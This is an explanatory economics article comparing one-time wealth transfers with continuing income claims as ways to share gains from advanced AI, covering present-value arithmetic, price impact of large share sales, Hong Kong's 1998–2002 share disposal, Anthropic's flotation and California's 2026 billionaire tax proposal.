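# One-time wealth transfers and continuing income claims in plans to share the gains from advanced AI

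## Taking wealth once, owning it, or taxing its income: the basic arithmetic

Some plans to share the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) take wealth once, at a fixed date, and give it to the public. Others leave the wealth in place and claim part of the income it produces each year. Economists call an amount held at one moment a stock and an amount received over time a flow. A founder's fortune is a stock, and the yearly profit of the founder's company is a flow.

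The two are closely related, because investors value a company mainly for the profit they expect from it. In theory, a state can therefore collect the same amount either way, but simple arithmetic shows why the results can differ a great deal in practice.

### Who earns the income from AI

A country's income goes partly to workers, as wages and benefits, and partly to the owners of assets, as profit, dividends and interest. The owners' part, called the capital share, has historically moved between 20% and 40% in rich countries. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell argues that the share has stayed roughly stable because machines need people. A carpenter with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As owners add equipment, each new piece earns less, while workers with better equipment become more valuable and their wages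 rise. If AI and robots could do every job, machines would stay useful however many there were, and Trammell expects the capital share would then climb towards 100%.

Not everyone accepts the forecast. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objected that the essay conflates several questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. In an example from Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the labour share rises. People in the example enjoy both machine-made goods and human work, want each less as they get more of it, and could live well on machine-made goods alone. If human work stays at one unit while machine-made goods grow from one unit to ten, labour's share of spending rises from about 9% to about 99% under Forethought's formula, because the price of machine-made goods falls faster than their quantity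 grows.

Recent US figures do not settle whether AI is reducing workers' share of output. Workers in US businesses outside farming received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). The remainder includes taxes on production and imports as well as capital income. Haver Analytics excluded those taxes and concluded, with data to early 2026, that the fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". In Fortune (2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributed the recent decline to productivity gains that largely predate the AI boom.

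The case for planning rests mostly on what AI may do next. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two possible outcomes without predicting either. Competition might turn AI into a cheap commodity whose benefits reach almost everyone, or a few firms might dominate, with the returns going mainly to their owners.

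If a few firms dominate, much depends on who owns the companies, chips and data centres. The poorest half of US households held 1.1% of company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 1% owned 31.7% of all household wealth in late 2025, CBS News reported. Private companies, which small investors mostly cannot buy into, now hold 19% of US corporate capital by Trammell's count, up from 8% in 2000.

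### Selling the asset, keeping it or taxing it

Suppose a government wants the public to have half of what an AI company is worth. It can take half the shares, liquidate them (sell them for cash) and pay out the proceeds. It can instead impose a one-time levy, a tax on wealth assessed once at a fixed date. The owners then have to find the money, and an owner whose fortune is all in one company may have to sell shares to raise it.

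The government can also take the shares and keep them unsold, which is a transfer in kind because the asset itself changes hands. The shares could be held by a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or for payments to citizens. They could also go to individuals, as in universal basic capital, which gives every person income-producing assets of their own, sometimes with limits on selling them.

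Under the remaining design, shareholders keep their shares and the government taxes the income from them each year. The revenue could pay for a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone.

How a state raises money and how people receive it are separate choices. A cash payment need not come from a tax, for example. Alaska's sovereign wealth fund distributes dividends to residents, while Norway's pays for public services. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) leaves aside how the money is raised and compares only what citizens get. Its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) includes robots that can do physical work. The paper ranks the schemes by how much control over the capital citizens gain, rather than how much money.

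### What a future payment is worth today

A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can earn a return in the meantime. If investors can earn 8% a year, $100 today becomes $108 in a year, so a promise of $108 in a year is worth $100 today. The present value of a stream of payments is the sum of the payments after each is discounted in this way.

Take an asset that pays its owners for ever. Call the payment due in a year D, the yearly return investors require r, and the yearly growth of the payments g. The present value P is then

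P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as r is larger than g the terms shrink, and the sum settles at

**P = D/(r − g)**

If g were as large as r, the sum would be infinite, so the formula does not work for an economy in which profits grow explosively forever. It is a reasonable first approximation for more ordinary growth.

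Suppose an AI company will pay its owners $100 billion in profit next year, with r at 8% and g at 3%. The company is worth $100 billion divided by the 5% gap between the two rates, or $2 trillion, so half of it is worth $1 trillion. A claim to half of every future payment starts at $50 billion and grows by 3% a year, so it is worth $50 billion divided by 0.05, which is also $1 trillion.

| Design | Value to the public on day one | Cash paid in year 1 | Cash paid in year 10 |
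| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell half the shares, pay out the cash | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | nothing |
| Take half the shares and keep them | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $65 billion |
| Tax half of the yearly profit | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $65 billion |

A public that received the cash could invest it to get the same growing income the shares would have paid. At an 8% return, $1 trillion earns $80 billion in the first year. If the public spends $50 billion and reinvests $30 billion, it starts the second year with $1.03 trillion and can spend $51.5 billion. A sovereign wealth fund does this with a payout rule, which sets how much the government may take from the fund each year, in this case 5%.

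If the money were split among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, each would get either about $2,900 once or about $147 in the first year and slowly rising amounts after that. The two options have the same present value, although the lump sum looks far more generous.

Payments in the first ten years account for only 38% of the company's $2 trillion value, and later payments account for the other 62%. A company that puts all its profit into new data centres may pay its owners nothing for years and still have very expensive shares, because buyers are paying for the payouts they expect later. A tax on payouts would collect nothing from that company during those years.

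### When the designs are equivalent

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) proved that, for a whole economy, a constant tax on consumption is equivalent to a constant tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing capital. For example, a saver with $100 who faces a 25% sales tax can buy $80 worth of goods. A 20% levy on the savings, with no sales tax, also leaves $80 to spend. If the saver first earns an 8% return for a year, they can buy $86.40 worth of goods in either case.

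Two assumptions in the proof matter for AI wealth. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government saves and invests the early revenue from a levy, because a levy raises money at once while a consumption tax raises it over decades. Taking the wealth and spending it within the year would be a different policy. The proof also combines each household's lifetime income and spending into one budget, which assumes that people can borrow freely against future income.

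For the $2 trillion company, the three designs match under five conditions:

- **The shares sell at their quoted price.** If a very large sale pushes the price down (an effect called price impact), the sale raises less than $1 trillion, while the other designs need no sale.
- **Both sides discount the future alike and can borrow.** To people paying 20% on their debts, half of the profit stream is worth about $294 billion, so they would much rather have the cash.
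- **Investment does not change.** If a yearly tax leads companies to build less, future profit shrinks and half of it is worth less than $1 trillion.
- **Governments keep their promises.** If a later government repeals the tax after ten years, the public will have received payments worth only about $378 billion.
- **Everyone foresees growth correctly.** If profit grows by 5% a year and not 3%, half the company turns out to be worth $1.67 trillion, and a public that sold has missed the difference.

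A government can deliberately prevent the borrowing condition from being met. Trammell and Ho mention that it might forbid people to borrow against their future basic income, as US law does with social security, to stop them impoverishing themselves later. But then someone with an urgent debt could not turn $147 a year into $2,900 today, even if the $2,900 would be much more useful.

Whether a tax reduces investment depends on which part of the profit it falls on. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and investors need a return of 8% a year, or $800 million, to make building it worthwhile. Economists call this the normal return, and anything above it rent. If the data centre earns $1.1 billion a year, $300 million of that is rent. A tax on half of all the profit leaves the owners with $550 million, or 5.5%, and investors who expect this tax will not build the next one. A tax on half of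 the rent alone leaves $950 million, or 9.5%, so they still build. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxing rent heavily where a government can identify it. They also warn that a high profit may be compensation for risk, which a tax office will easily mistake for rent if it looks only at the investments that succeeded.

A levy on existing wealth avoids this problem if it is unexpected and never repeated, since nobody can undo last year's decision to build data centres. But once new data centres stand, the government has the same reason to tax them as it had the first time, so people doubt a promise to tax wealth only once. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the promise is best to make now but tempting to break later. If investors expect a second levy, the first one discourages building much as a yearly tax would. Korinek and Lockwood treat explicit levies on existing capital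 as impractical partly for this reason, and partly because critics can call them expropriation.

They argue for public shareholdings on the grounds that growth is uncertain. If AI stalls, the shares earn modest returns; if it transforms the economy, the returns are likely to rise just as revenue from taxing wages falls. A fixed percentage tax on profit would also bring in more as profits rose. The sale doesn't protect the public in this way, because the public's gain depends on what buyers expected on the day they bought. But if profit grew by only 1% a year, half the company would turn out to be worth $714 billion, and the public would have been better off selling it for $1 trillion.

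### Why quoted wealth is not spending money

People often divide billionaires' wealth by the population to estimate what each person could have. The richest 0.1% of US households, a much larger group than billionaires, held $25.07 trillion in net worth in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Divided among 340 million people, that is about $74,000 each.

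No government could pay everyone $74,000 this way and have the money buy what $74,000 buys now. The quoted figure values all company shares at a price at which investors trade only a small fraction of them on a given day, and trying to sell them all would push that price down. If the richest households had to sell, the buyers would have to be other Americans or foreigners, using their own savings or borrowed money.

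Even a perfect sale would not create anything new to consume, because data centres and factories do not become consumer goods when their owners change. The sum is nearly a year's US output, and people already use most of that output. If everyone tried to spend an extra $74,000 in the same year, much of the money would go on higher prices and imports.

The $74,000 is also a stock of wealth, which people can spend only once. Under the 5% payout rule from the example, it would support about $3,700 per person in the first year. That is a sizeable income for a poor household, but it depends on somebody keeping the assets productive.

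### A lower share price and a lost machine

The market value of wealth can also fall while the economy produces as much as before. The value of shares and funds held by the richest 0.1% fell from $13.68 trillion to $13.33 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Part of this drop of about $350 billion may reflect sales, or households moving in and out of the group. US businesses outside farming increased their output in the same quarter, according to preliminary official estimates cited by Indeed Hiring Lab.

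The formula separates the two kinds of loss. If investors start to require a 9% return instead of 8%, the price of the company in the example falls from $2 trillion to $1.67 trillion, but it still earns $100 billion and its chips still run. If a fire destroys half its data centres and cuts its profit to $50 billion, the price falls to $1 trillion and customers also lose the services those data centres provided.

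Price and profit can move in opposite directions. Trammell expects AI to raise companies' total dividends but allows that share prices may fall. If profit rises to $120 billion and expected growth to 4%, but the return investors require rises to 11%, the company is worth only $1.71 trillion. A tax on its profit would then collect more than before, while a levy based on its share price would collect less.

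Low share prices can do damage later on. A company worth $2 trillion that raises $100 billion by issuing new shares gives the new shareholders just under 5% of the company, but at a value of $1 trillion it has to give them about 9%. Existing owners who dislike this dilution, the fall in their percentage stake, may cancel the new data centre instead. A slump also reduces households' wealth. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, against about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. The economic cost of a levy therefore depends on the projects companies drop and the spending households cut in the following years, and the fall in share prices on the day of the announcement is at best a rough guide to either.

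## What selling very large shareholdings does to their price

A company's quoted value is the price of its latest trade multiplied by its number of shares. If a company has 10 billion shares and the latest sold for $200, its quoted value is $2 trillion, even if only a few million shares were traded that day. The $200 is a good guide to what the next few shares would sell for, but an owner who wants to sell a billion will run out of buyers at that price and have to sell the rest for less, perhaps $190 or $160.

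### Who can buy when a large owner has to sell

Suppose a founder has to sell $100 billion of shares in their company to pay a one-time levy. Dealers, the banks and trading firms that buy shares to resell them, will take some for a few days. Index funds, which hold every company in an index in proportion to its size, have no spare cash unless savers send them more. Some indexes count only shares that are free to trade, so funds tracking them would buy part of the founder's holding, but they would have to sell other companies' shares to pay for it. Pension funds have a little more freedom, though many aim to keep a set fraction of their money in shares and the rest in bonds.

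*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) found few investors with enough available money to steady the whole US stock market. Dealers held less than 0.5% of the market. Hedge funds, which are freer to buy underpriced shares, held under 4% just before the 2008 financial crisis. During the crisis they sold, mostly because their investors withdrew money or because they reached borrowing limits. In their 2023 revision of the paper, Gabaix and Koijen found that even very rich households move little money in or out of shares when prices change.

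The remaining buyers want a higher return. If the founder has to offer 9% a year instead of 8% to attract enough of them, the company's value falls to $1.67 trillion, as in the earlier example. Every other shareholder's stake loses value in the same proportion, even though they have sold nothing.

A sale across the whole market is harder to absorb, because investors cannot make room for it by selling other companies' shares. Suppose funds own 80 shares, priced at $1 each, and $20 of bonds, and must keep 80% of their money in shares. A government now sells them 1% more, or 0.8 of a share. At the old price they would end up with $80.80 of shares and $19.20 of bonds, which is more than 80% in shares, so they bid less. But a lower price also reduces the value of the 80 shares they already own, and therefore the total amount they can keep in shares. They are back at 80% only when the price has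 fallen to about 95 cents, so a sale of 1% lowers the value of every share by about 5%.

Gabaix and Koijen call the percentage change in price for each 1% bought or sold the multiplier, M. In their model it is

**M = 1/(1 − θ + κδ)**

Here θ is the fraction of fund money in shares, δ is the yearly dividend as a fraction of the share price, and κ measures how strongly funds buy when expected returns rise. With θ at 80% and κ at zero, M is 5, as in the example. Gabaix and Koijen set θ at 87.5%, δ at 3.4% and κ at 1, which makes M about 6, or 5 if the flow of money gradually reverses. With κ at 20 instead of 1, M would be only about 1.2.

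### How far prices fall in practice

Measuring the multiplier is difficult because prices and purchases affect each other, and good news raises both. Gabaix and Koijen therefore looked for purchases with a cause specific to one large group of investors. If pension funds, for example, bought more in a quarter than economic growth and other investors' behaviour would predict, the unpredicted part of their buying should be unrelated to that quarter's news. Gabaix and Koijen added up these unpredicted amounts for each quarter from 1993 to 2018, giving larger investors more weight, and compared the totals with the US market's movements.

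They estimate that moving $1 from bonds into shares adds about $5 to the value of the whole market, and that moving $1 out removes about $5. The $5 is a round figure. Their two main estimates were 7.1 and 5.3, with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.1, and their robustness checks ranged from 3.5 to 8. The estimated effect did not fade over the following year, though the margin of error became very wide.

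Most economists would have expected large purchases or sales to have almost no effect on the stock market's total value. Before releasing their paper, Gabaix and Koijen asked 294 people, through Twitter and an online finance seminar, how much a $1 billion purchase would add to that value, and the median answer in both groups was zero. In standard models, the multiplier is between 0.05 and 0.1. If forced sales pushed shares well below the present value of their profits, patient buyers could earn unusually high returns, and competition among them would push prices back up. Marginal Revolution's *This piece is proving to have legs* (2021) raised this concern, writing that the hypothesis "implies excess returns". Gabaix and Koijen reply that hardly any investors have both the cash and the permission to buy when others are selling.

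Sometimes patient buyers do arrive, but late. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites a study of mutual funds that had to sell shares because savers were withdrawing money. The shares those funds held in common fell in price and later recovered. A government that had already sold its shares would not benefit from such a recovery.

The size of the multiplier is also much less certain than its direction. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) used the same kind of data but allowed each group of investors to respond differently to prices, and got the equivalent of a multiplier of 20. Studies using other methods, collected in Gabaix and Koijen's revision, found 1.5 to 2.3 for US dividend payments, 2.2 for pension funds in Chile and 2.6 to 6.5 for China. In *A Bound on Price Impact and Disagreement*, van der Beck, Bretscher and Fu (2025) reason that because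 share prices swing a great deal while investors trade rather little, investors must either agree with each other almost all the time or be insensitive to price. If they are insensitive, large sales will move prices a lot. The evidence against a multiplier near zero looks strong across both similar and independent methods, but anything from about 1.5 to 6.5 is defensible for a whole market.

The effect is smaller for a single company, because an investor can easily sell shares in one carmaker to buy shares in another that have become cheap. Most estimates of the multiplier in the revision lie between 0.3 and 2.5, so selling 1% of a company's shares lowers their price by around 1%. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, reached a similar figure from the way traders place orders, with larger effects for volatile shares and smaller ones for heavily traded shares. These figures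 mostly measure a company's share price relative to the rest of the market, so they are a poor guide to a levy that makes the owners of every AI company sell at once. For groups of similar companies, the studies that Gabaix and Koijen list found multipliers of about 5.

### Selling part of a $14 trillion sector

Suppose AI companies are together worth $14 trillion and the government, or the owners it taxes, must sell some of the shares. The table shows the cash the sale would raise if every share sold at the final, lower price. The last column is for the funds with the 80% rule, and assumes that these funds own the rest of the sector and receive no new money.

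| Part sold | Quoted value | Cash with a multiplier of 1 | Cash with a multiplier of 5 | Cash from funds with the 80% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $140 billion | $139 billion | $133 billion | $133 billion |
| 10% | $1.4 trillion | $1.26 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 50% | $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | no possible answer | $1.2 trillion |

The choice of method hardly matters for a 1% sale, but for a 50% sale a multiplier of 5 implies that the price falls by 250%, even though a share price cannot fall by more than 100%. Gabaix and Koijen estimated their figure from ordinary quarterly movements of money, in which investor groups on average shift at most about 0.5% of the market between them, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for a sale a hundred times larger.

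Falling prices attract new kinds of buyer. The $2 trillion company earns 5% of its price in profit each year. At half the price it would earn 10%, which might tempt foreign investors or bondholders who had never considered it. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* describes a pattern found in several markets, called the square-root law, in which a trade 100 times as large moves the price only 10 times as far. If a 1% sale lowered the price by 5%, a 50% sale would then lower it by about 35%. The calculation for the funds with the 80% rule gives a much larger fall, 83%, because the funds run short of cash, so selling five times as many shares brings in only about 30% more money. Nobody has observed a sale of half a sector this large, so the bottom row is closer to guesswork than to a forecast.

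### Hong Kong, 1998 to 2002

Hong Kong's government has both bought and sold a very large shareholding. In August 1998 speculators were betting against the Hong Kong dollar and Hong Kong shares at the same time, and the government responded by buying shares. It spent HK$118 billion (about US$15 billion) over ten trading days on the 33 companies in the Hang Seng Index, according to *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019), published by the HKMA, Hong Kong's central bank. Norman Chan, who wrote the account and was then head of the HKMA, had run the later sale of the shares. On the last day of buying, 28 August, the HKMA was almost the only buyer in the market, and the index closed 18% above its level when the buying started.

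Gabaix and Koijen put the purchases at 6% of the market. Bhanot (2006), in *Anatomy of a Government Intervention in Index Stocks*, found that the shares gained 24% more than normal and kept the gain for at least eight weeks. Dividing 24 by 6 gives a multiplier of 4, close to the US estimate. But the gains followed the total amount the government bought rather than the amount it bought of each company, which suggested to Bhanot that investors were reacting to news of the intervention and not to the pressure of the purchases. Buying pressure on the whole market could produce the same pattern, but Gabaix and Koijen call the effect "not entirely well-identified", and a battle with speculators during a panic is an unusual setting in which to measure it.

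By some analysts' estimates, the government now owned about a third of the circulating shares of these companies, and it wanted to return them to private owners without disturbing the market. Investment banks proposed auctions and sales of large blocks. Chan saw problems with all of them:

- A fixed timetable might force the government to sell into a falling market.
- A flexible timetable would leave traders guessing which shares it would sell next.
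- A large discount would tempt buyers to resell at once, which would push the price down again.
- Companies that expected more discounted sales might put off raising money of their own.

The government instead put shares into the Tracker Fund, which held all the companies in the index, and sold units of the fund to the public in November 1999. Its advisers wanted a large discount, but Chan insisted on a modest one at the start, plus a bonus for small local investors who kept their units. They would get one free unit for every 20 they held after a year, and another for every 15 after two years. Anyone who kept their units for the full two years would have 28 for every 25 they had bought, according to the financial website Webb-site. The bonus cut the effective price by about 11%, from HK$12.88 to HK$11.50, and because it came late, it gave nobody a reason to sell on the first day. The offer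 raised HK$33.3 billion, and more than 184,000 local investors took part.

Selling the rest took nearly three years. The government capped further sales each quarter. The cap for early 2000 was about HK$12 billion, according to the HKMA's *Tracker Fund of Hong Kong* (1999). Traders could buy units up to the cap at the day's average price. This was profitable when the market had risen during the day, so the government sold mainly on days when prices rose. By the time the programme ended in October 2002, it had sold another HK$107 billion this way "with minimal disruption to the market", according to the Hong Kong Yearbook's *Disposal Programme for the Exchange Fund's Hong Kong Equity Portfolio*.

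That verdict comes from the seller, and Webb-site's *Tracker Fund of Hong Kong* warned early on that the method would bring government shares onto the market whenever prices rose, which would limit the rise. If so, part of the price impact was gains that shareholders missed, which nobody can observe directly.

The government did well financially. It received HK$140.4 billion from the sales and HK$24.6 billion in dividends and other income, and kept shares worth HK$51.3 billion. The difference between this total and the original HK$118 billion overstates the profit on the intervention, because the portfolio also included shares from another public fund. The market's recovery helped a great deal. According to Euromoney's *Hong Kong defying the prophets of doom*, the shares that had cost US$15 billion were worth $26 billion a year later. Unlike an owner with a tax bill due in the spring, Hong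 Kong could wait 15 months before its first sale and then adjust the pace to market demand.

### What Anthropic's flotation shows about demand for AI shares

The AI company Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Associated Press valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, while Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, valued it at over $1.3 trillion. On those figures, Anthropic sold about 5% to 7% of the company.

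The share price has moved a lot since the flotation, in which buyers paid $83 a share. It passed $111 as trading opened on 19 November and closed at just over $97, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later it fell below $83, a drop that an analyst quoted in Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) called "the real price discovery". AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that the price touched $73.85 that week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November. Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, or roughly $120.

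Investors absorbed $81 billion of Anthropic shares without a lasting fall in the price. But the large price swings within two weeks make it impossible to isolate the effect of the sale, and the conditions were favourable. Anthropic chose the date and the amount, and it set aside up to 20% of the offer for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The $81 billion also went to the company, so buyers got shares in a business with that much more to spend. When owners sell shares to pay a levy, the money goes to the state instead.

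Plans to share AI wealth involve far larger amounts. Half of a $1.75 trillion company is $875 billion, nearly 11 times the record flotation. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $156 billion in roughly half a year, and at that pace, selling half of a $14 trillion sector would take more than 20 years. The public fund in the Sanders bill would take half the shares of large AI companies, but it would face this problem only to the extent that the bill lets it sell them.

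### Whether citizens could buy the shares themselves

If the government pays out the cash from a sale, citizens could use it to buy the shares. If they spent all of it that way, there would be no reason for the price to fall, but the government could have just given them the shares instead of selling them.

People would spend much of the money on things other than shares. Many poorer households have debts or bills to pay first. Gabaix and Koijen also cite evidence that households spend more of a dollar they receive as a dividend than of a dollar by which their shares rise in value, and a government cheque is more like a dividend. Suppose the government sells 10% of the sector and citizens put a fifth of the proceeds back into AI shares. The net sale is then 8%, and with a multiplier of 5 the price falls by 40% instead of 50%. The shops and companies where people spend the rest may save some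 of it, but only part of those savings would go into shares. Timing is also a problem, because someone has to buy the shares before the government has cash to hand out, unless it borrows.

### Who gains from a low price

A low share price leaves the data centres running, but it moves wealth to whoever buys. If investors pay $0.9 trillion for shares quoted at $1.4 trillion and the price later recovers, they gain $0.5 trillion. This is awkward for a policy meant to spread wealth, because people with cash to invest during a slump are seldom those it was meant to help. Hong Kong reserved its loyalty bonus for small local investors, and a government selling AI shares could do something similar, though it would raise less money.

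A falling share price can also force taxpayers to sell more shares. An owner with $10 billion of shares who owes $1 billion in tax has to sell 10% of them at the quoted price. If other owners are selling too and the price falls by a third after the assessment, the owner has to sell 15% to pay the same bill, and the extra sales push the price down further. Valuation rules, such as those in California's 2026 plan for a one-time tax, determine whether the owner or the state bears the loss from such a fall.

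Cheap shares can also hold back later investment, a risk that worried Chan in Hong Kong even before the government had sold anything.

### How prices can fall before anyone sells

Investors pay for the profit they expect to keep. If they became certain that a government would take half of the $2 trillion company's profit every year, the company's value would drop to $1 trillion almost at once, with hardly any shares changing hands. If they thought there was a one-in-ten chance of such a tax, the value would drop by about 5%. A tax that was certain to start in ten years would lower it by about 31%, because profits after that point make up 62% of the company's value and the tax would take half of them.

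The missing $1 trillion in the first case is the present value of what the public will receive. Taking shares affects the price differently. If owners hand half their shares to a public fund, each share still earns the same profit, and its price need not fall unless investors expect worse management or further demands. If the company instead issues new shares to the fund until the fund owns half, each old share earns half as much profit, and its price halves.

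In South Korea, a suggestion alone may have moved share prices. On the night of 11 May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, wrote on Facebook that the country might use extra tax revenue from the AI boom to pay for a "national dividend". The next day the Kospi, the country's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1%. The remarks "fueled sharp swings", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026), and the market recovered some of its losses after Kim explained that he meant revenue from existing taxes. The index closed 2.29% down, with the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix down 2.28% and 2.39%, according to Kaohoon International's *South Korean Stocks Drop Sharply*.

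The timing makes it doubtful that the post caused the fall. The index opened 1.68% higher the morning after the post, and both chipmakers reached record prices before the market turned at about 10 a.m., according to The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?*. An earlier report, The Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI Plunges... Foreign Media Cite Yongbum Kim's AI National Dividend Proposal*, had placed the fall immediately after the post. Analysts also blamed profit-taking by foreign investors after a rise of nearly 80% that year, upcoming US inflation figures and trouble in the Middle East. Investors may have needed a few hours to notice the post, or foreign press coverage of it, but the index alone cannot show this.

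Even if fear of a new tax caused the whole 2.3% fall, that fear was modest, equivalent to a 23% chance of losing a tenth of all future profit. The idea persisted after Kim clarified it. *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) reports that the chipmakers still faced this pressure in July, although the two groups had by then promised to invest 4,755 trillion won ($3.05 trillion) in chips and AI infrastructure.

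## One-time taxes on wealth: California in 2026 and West Germany in 1952

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of the state's billionaires, including some of the largest fortunes of the AI boom. The money would have gone mostly to replace federal funding that Congress had cut from health care for poorer residents. West Germany adopted a far heavier levy in 1952, set at half of what people had owned in 1948 and collected over 30 years.

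*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) reports that the state's billionaires owned $843 billion at the end of 2022 and about $2.3 trillion in July 2026, and attributes the increase largely to AI. Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia together held 41% of the total. Billionaires pay little California income tax on this wealth, because the tax applies only when they sell shares or receive dividends or a salary. Page and Brin owed none on their Google holdings in 2019, 2020 or 2023.

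### What Proposition 40 would have taxed

The tax would have applied to a billionaire's whole net worth, not just the part above $1 billion. To avoid a sudden $50 million bill at the threshold, the drafters phased the rate in, from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. A person with $1.02 billion would have paid 1%, or $10.2 million, and one with $1.1 billion, $55 million. Within that band, each extra $1 million of wealth would have added about $550,000 to the bill on average.

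Anyone living in California on 1 January 2026 would have owed the tax on what they owned on 31 December 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*. Someone who moved to Texas in February would still have had to pay. The measure's sponsor, the health workers' union SEIU-UHW, filed it in October 2025, so billionaires had about 11 weeks to leave before the residency date.

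Houses and land that a person owned directly were exempt, because California's constitution already limits taxes on them. Pensions, most retirement accounts and the first $5 million of art, vehicles and similar property were also exempt. Taxable wealth included financial assets anywhere in the world and most large gifts made after 15 October 2025.

Shares traded on a stock exchange would have been valued at their market price on 31 December, so short-term price swings could have changed the tax a lot. The tax on a block of Anthropic shares, for example, would have been 44% higher at the closing price on 30 November than at the low point a few days earlier.

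Private companies have no daily price, so the drafters used a formula:

**value of a stake = fraction owned × (book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit)**

Book value is the company's assets minus its debts, as shown in its accounts, and the profit is a three-year average. Under the formula, a company with a book value of $1 billion and an average profit of $200 million is worth $2.5 billion, and a 40% stake in it is worth $1 billion.

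The formula works badly for a young AI company that loses money, since it counts losses as zero profit and leaves only the book value. The drafters therefore added a minimum, the valuation at which the company had sold shares in the previous two years. Anthropic's last two private funding rounds valued it at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank critical of the measure, warned that some owners could owe far more than 5%, partly because a rule presumed that an owner's stake in a private company was at least as large as their share of the votes. A founder with 10% of the shares and 50% of the votes would have owed 25% of their real stake. Galle, Gamage and colleagues replied in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* that such a founder could submit an appraisal instead, and that the rule did not apply to listed companies such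 as Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Paying without a forced sale

Owners could have paid in full in 2027 or in five equal yearly instalments, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance, in effect interest on a loan from the state. On a $1 billion tax bill, the charges would have been $60 million, $45 million, $30 million and $15 million, or $150 million in all.

Boll and colleagues assume that owners would have raised a third of the money by selling assets and the rest from cash or loans. That means sales of about $35 billion over five years. Selling 1% of a $14 trillion AI sector would mean selling about four times as much, $140 billion of shares, so the price impact of the tax sales would probably have been small. Owners would have borne any loss from lower prices, because the text ruled out valuing an asset at its forced-sale price. Zuckerberg made a deal with Meta to help him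 pay without losing his ownership stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

Founders whose wealth was almost all in private companies could also postpone part of the tax. If it exceeded the value of all their listed assets, they could defer the part they could not cover and later pay the state 5% of whatever they took out of the business. The state would have received little if the company failed and shared in the growth if it grew tenfold, so for these owners the levy would have worked much like a 5% public stake without voting rights.

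### How much it would have raised

Galle and colleagues, who include some of the measure's drafters, started from *Forbes* magazine's list of 213 California billionaires, who together held $2.18 trillion. Five per cent of that is $109 billion. They subtracted a tenth for avoidance and evasion and rounded the result to $100 billion. Boll and colleagues repeated the calculation using July 2026 wealth and got $104 billion. The two estimates are not independent, because the economist Emmanuel Saez worked on both and advised on the measure's design.

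In Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, researchers at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford University, arrived at $40 billion. They first excluded homes and people who had left California long before, above all Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, who moved to Hawaii in 2020. That left $94.2 billion before any avoidance. Excluding six billionaires who had publicly announced their departure by 1 January reduced the figure to $67.5 billion. Finally, they used studies of European wealth taxes to estimate how many others would leave or had left quietly.

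Boll and colleagues accept the correction for Ellison, which rising share prices have since offset. They dispute whether the billionaires who left changed their residence for tax purposes. That takes more than buying a house elsewhere, because California's tax authority also looks at where a person works and lives day to day. They concede that Page, who had spent little time in the state since late December 2025, might have won his case. Brin still worked at Google in Silicon Valley and divided his time between California and Nevada. Removing Page and three less wealthy billionaires lowers their estimate to $89 billion.

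| Estimate | Revenue from the levy |
| --- | --- |
| Galle and colleagues | $100 billion |
| Boll and colleagues, July 2026 wealth | $104 billion |
| Boll and colleagues, if four billionaires left in time | $89 billion |
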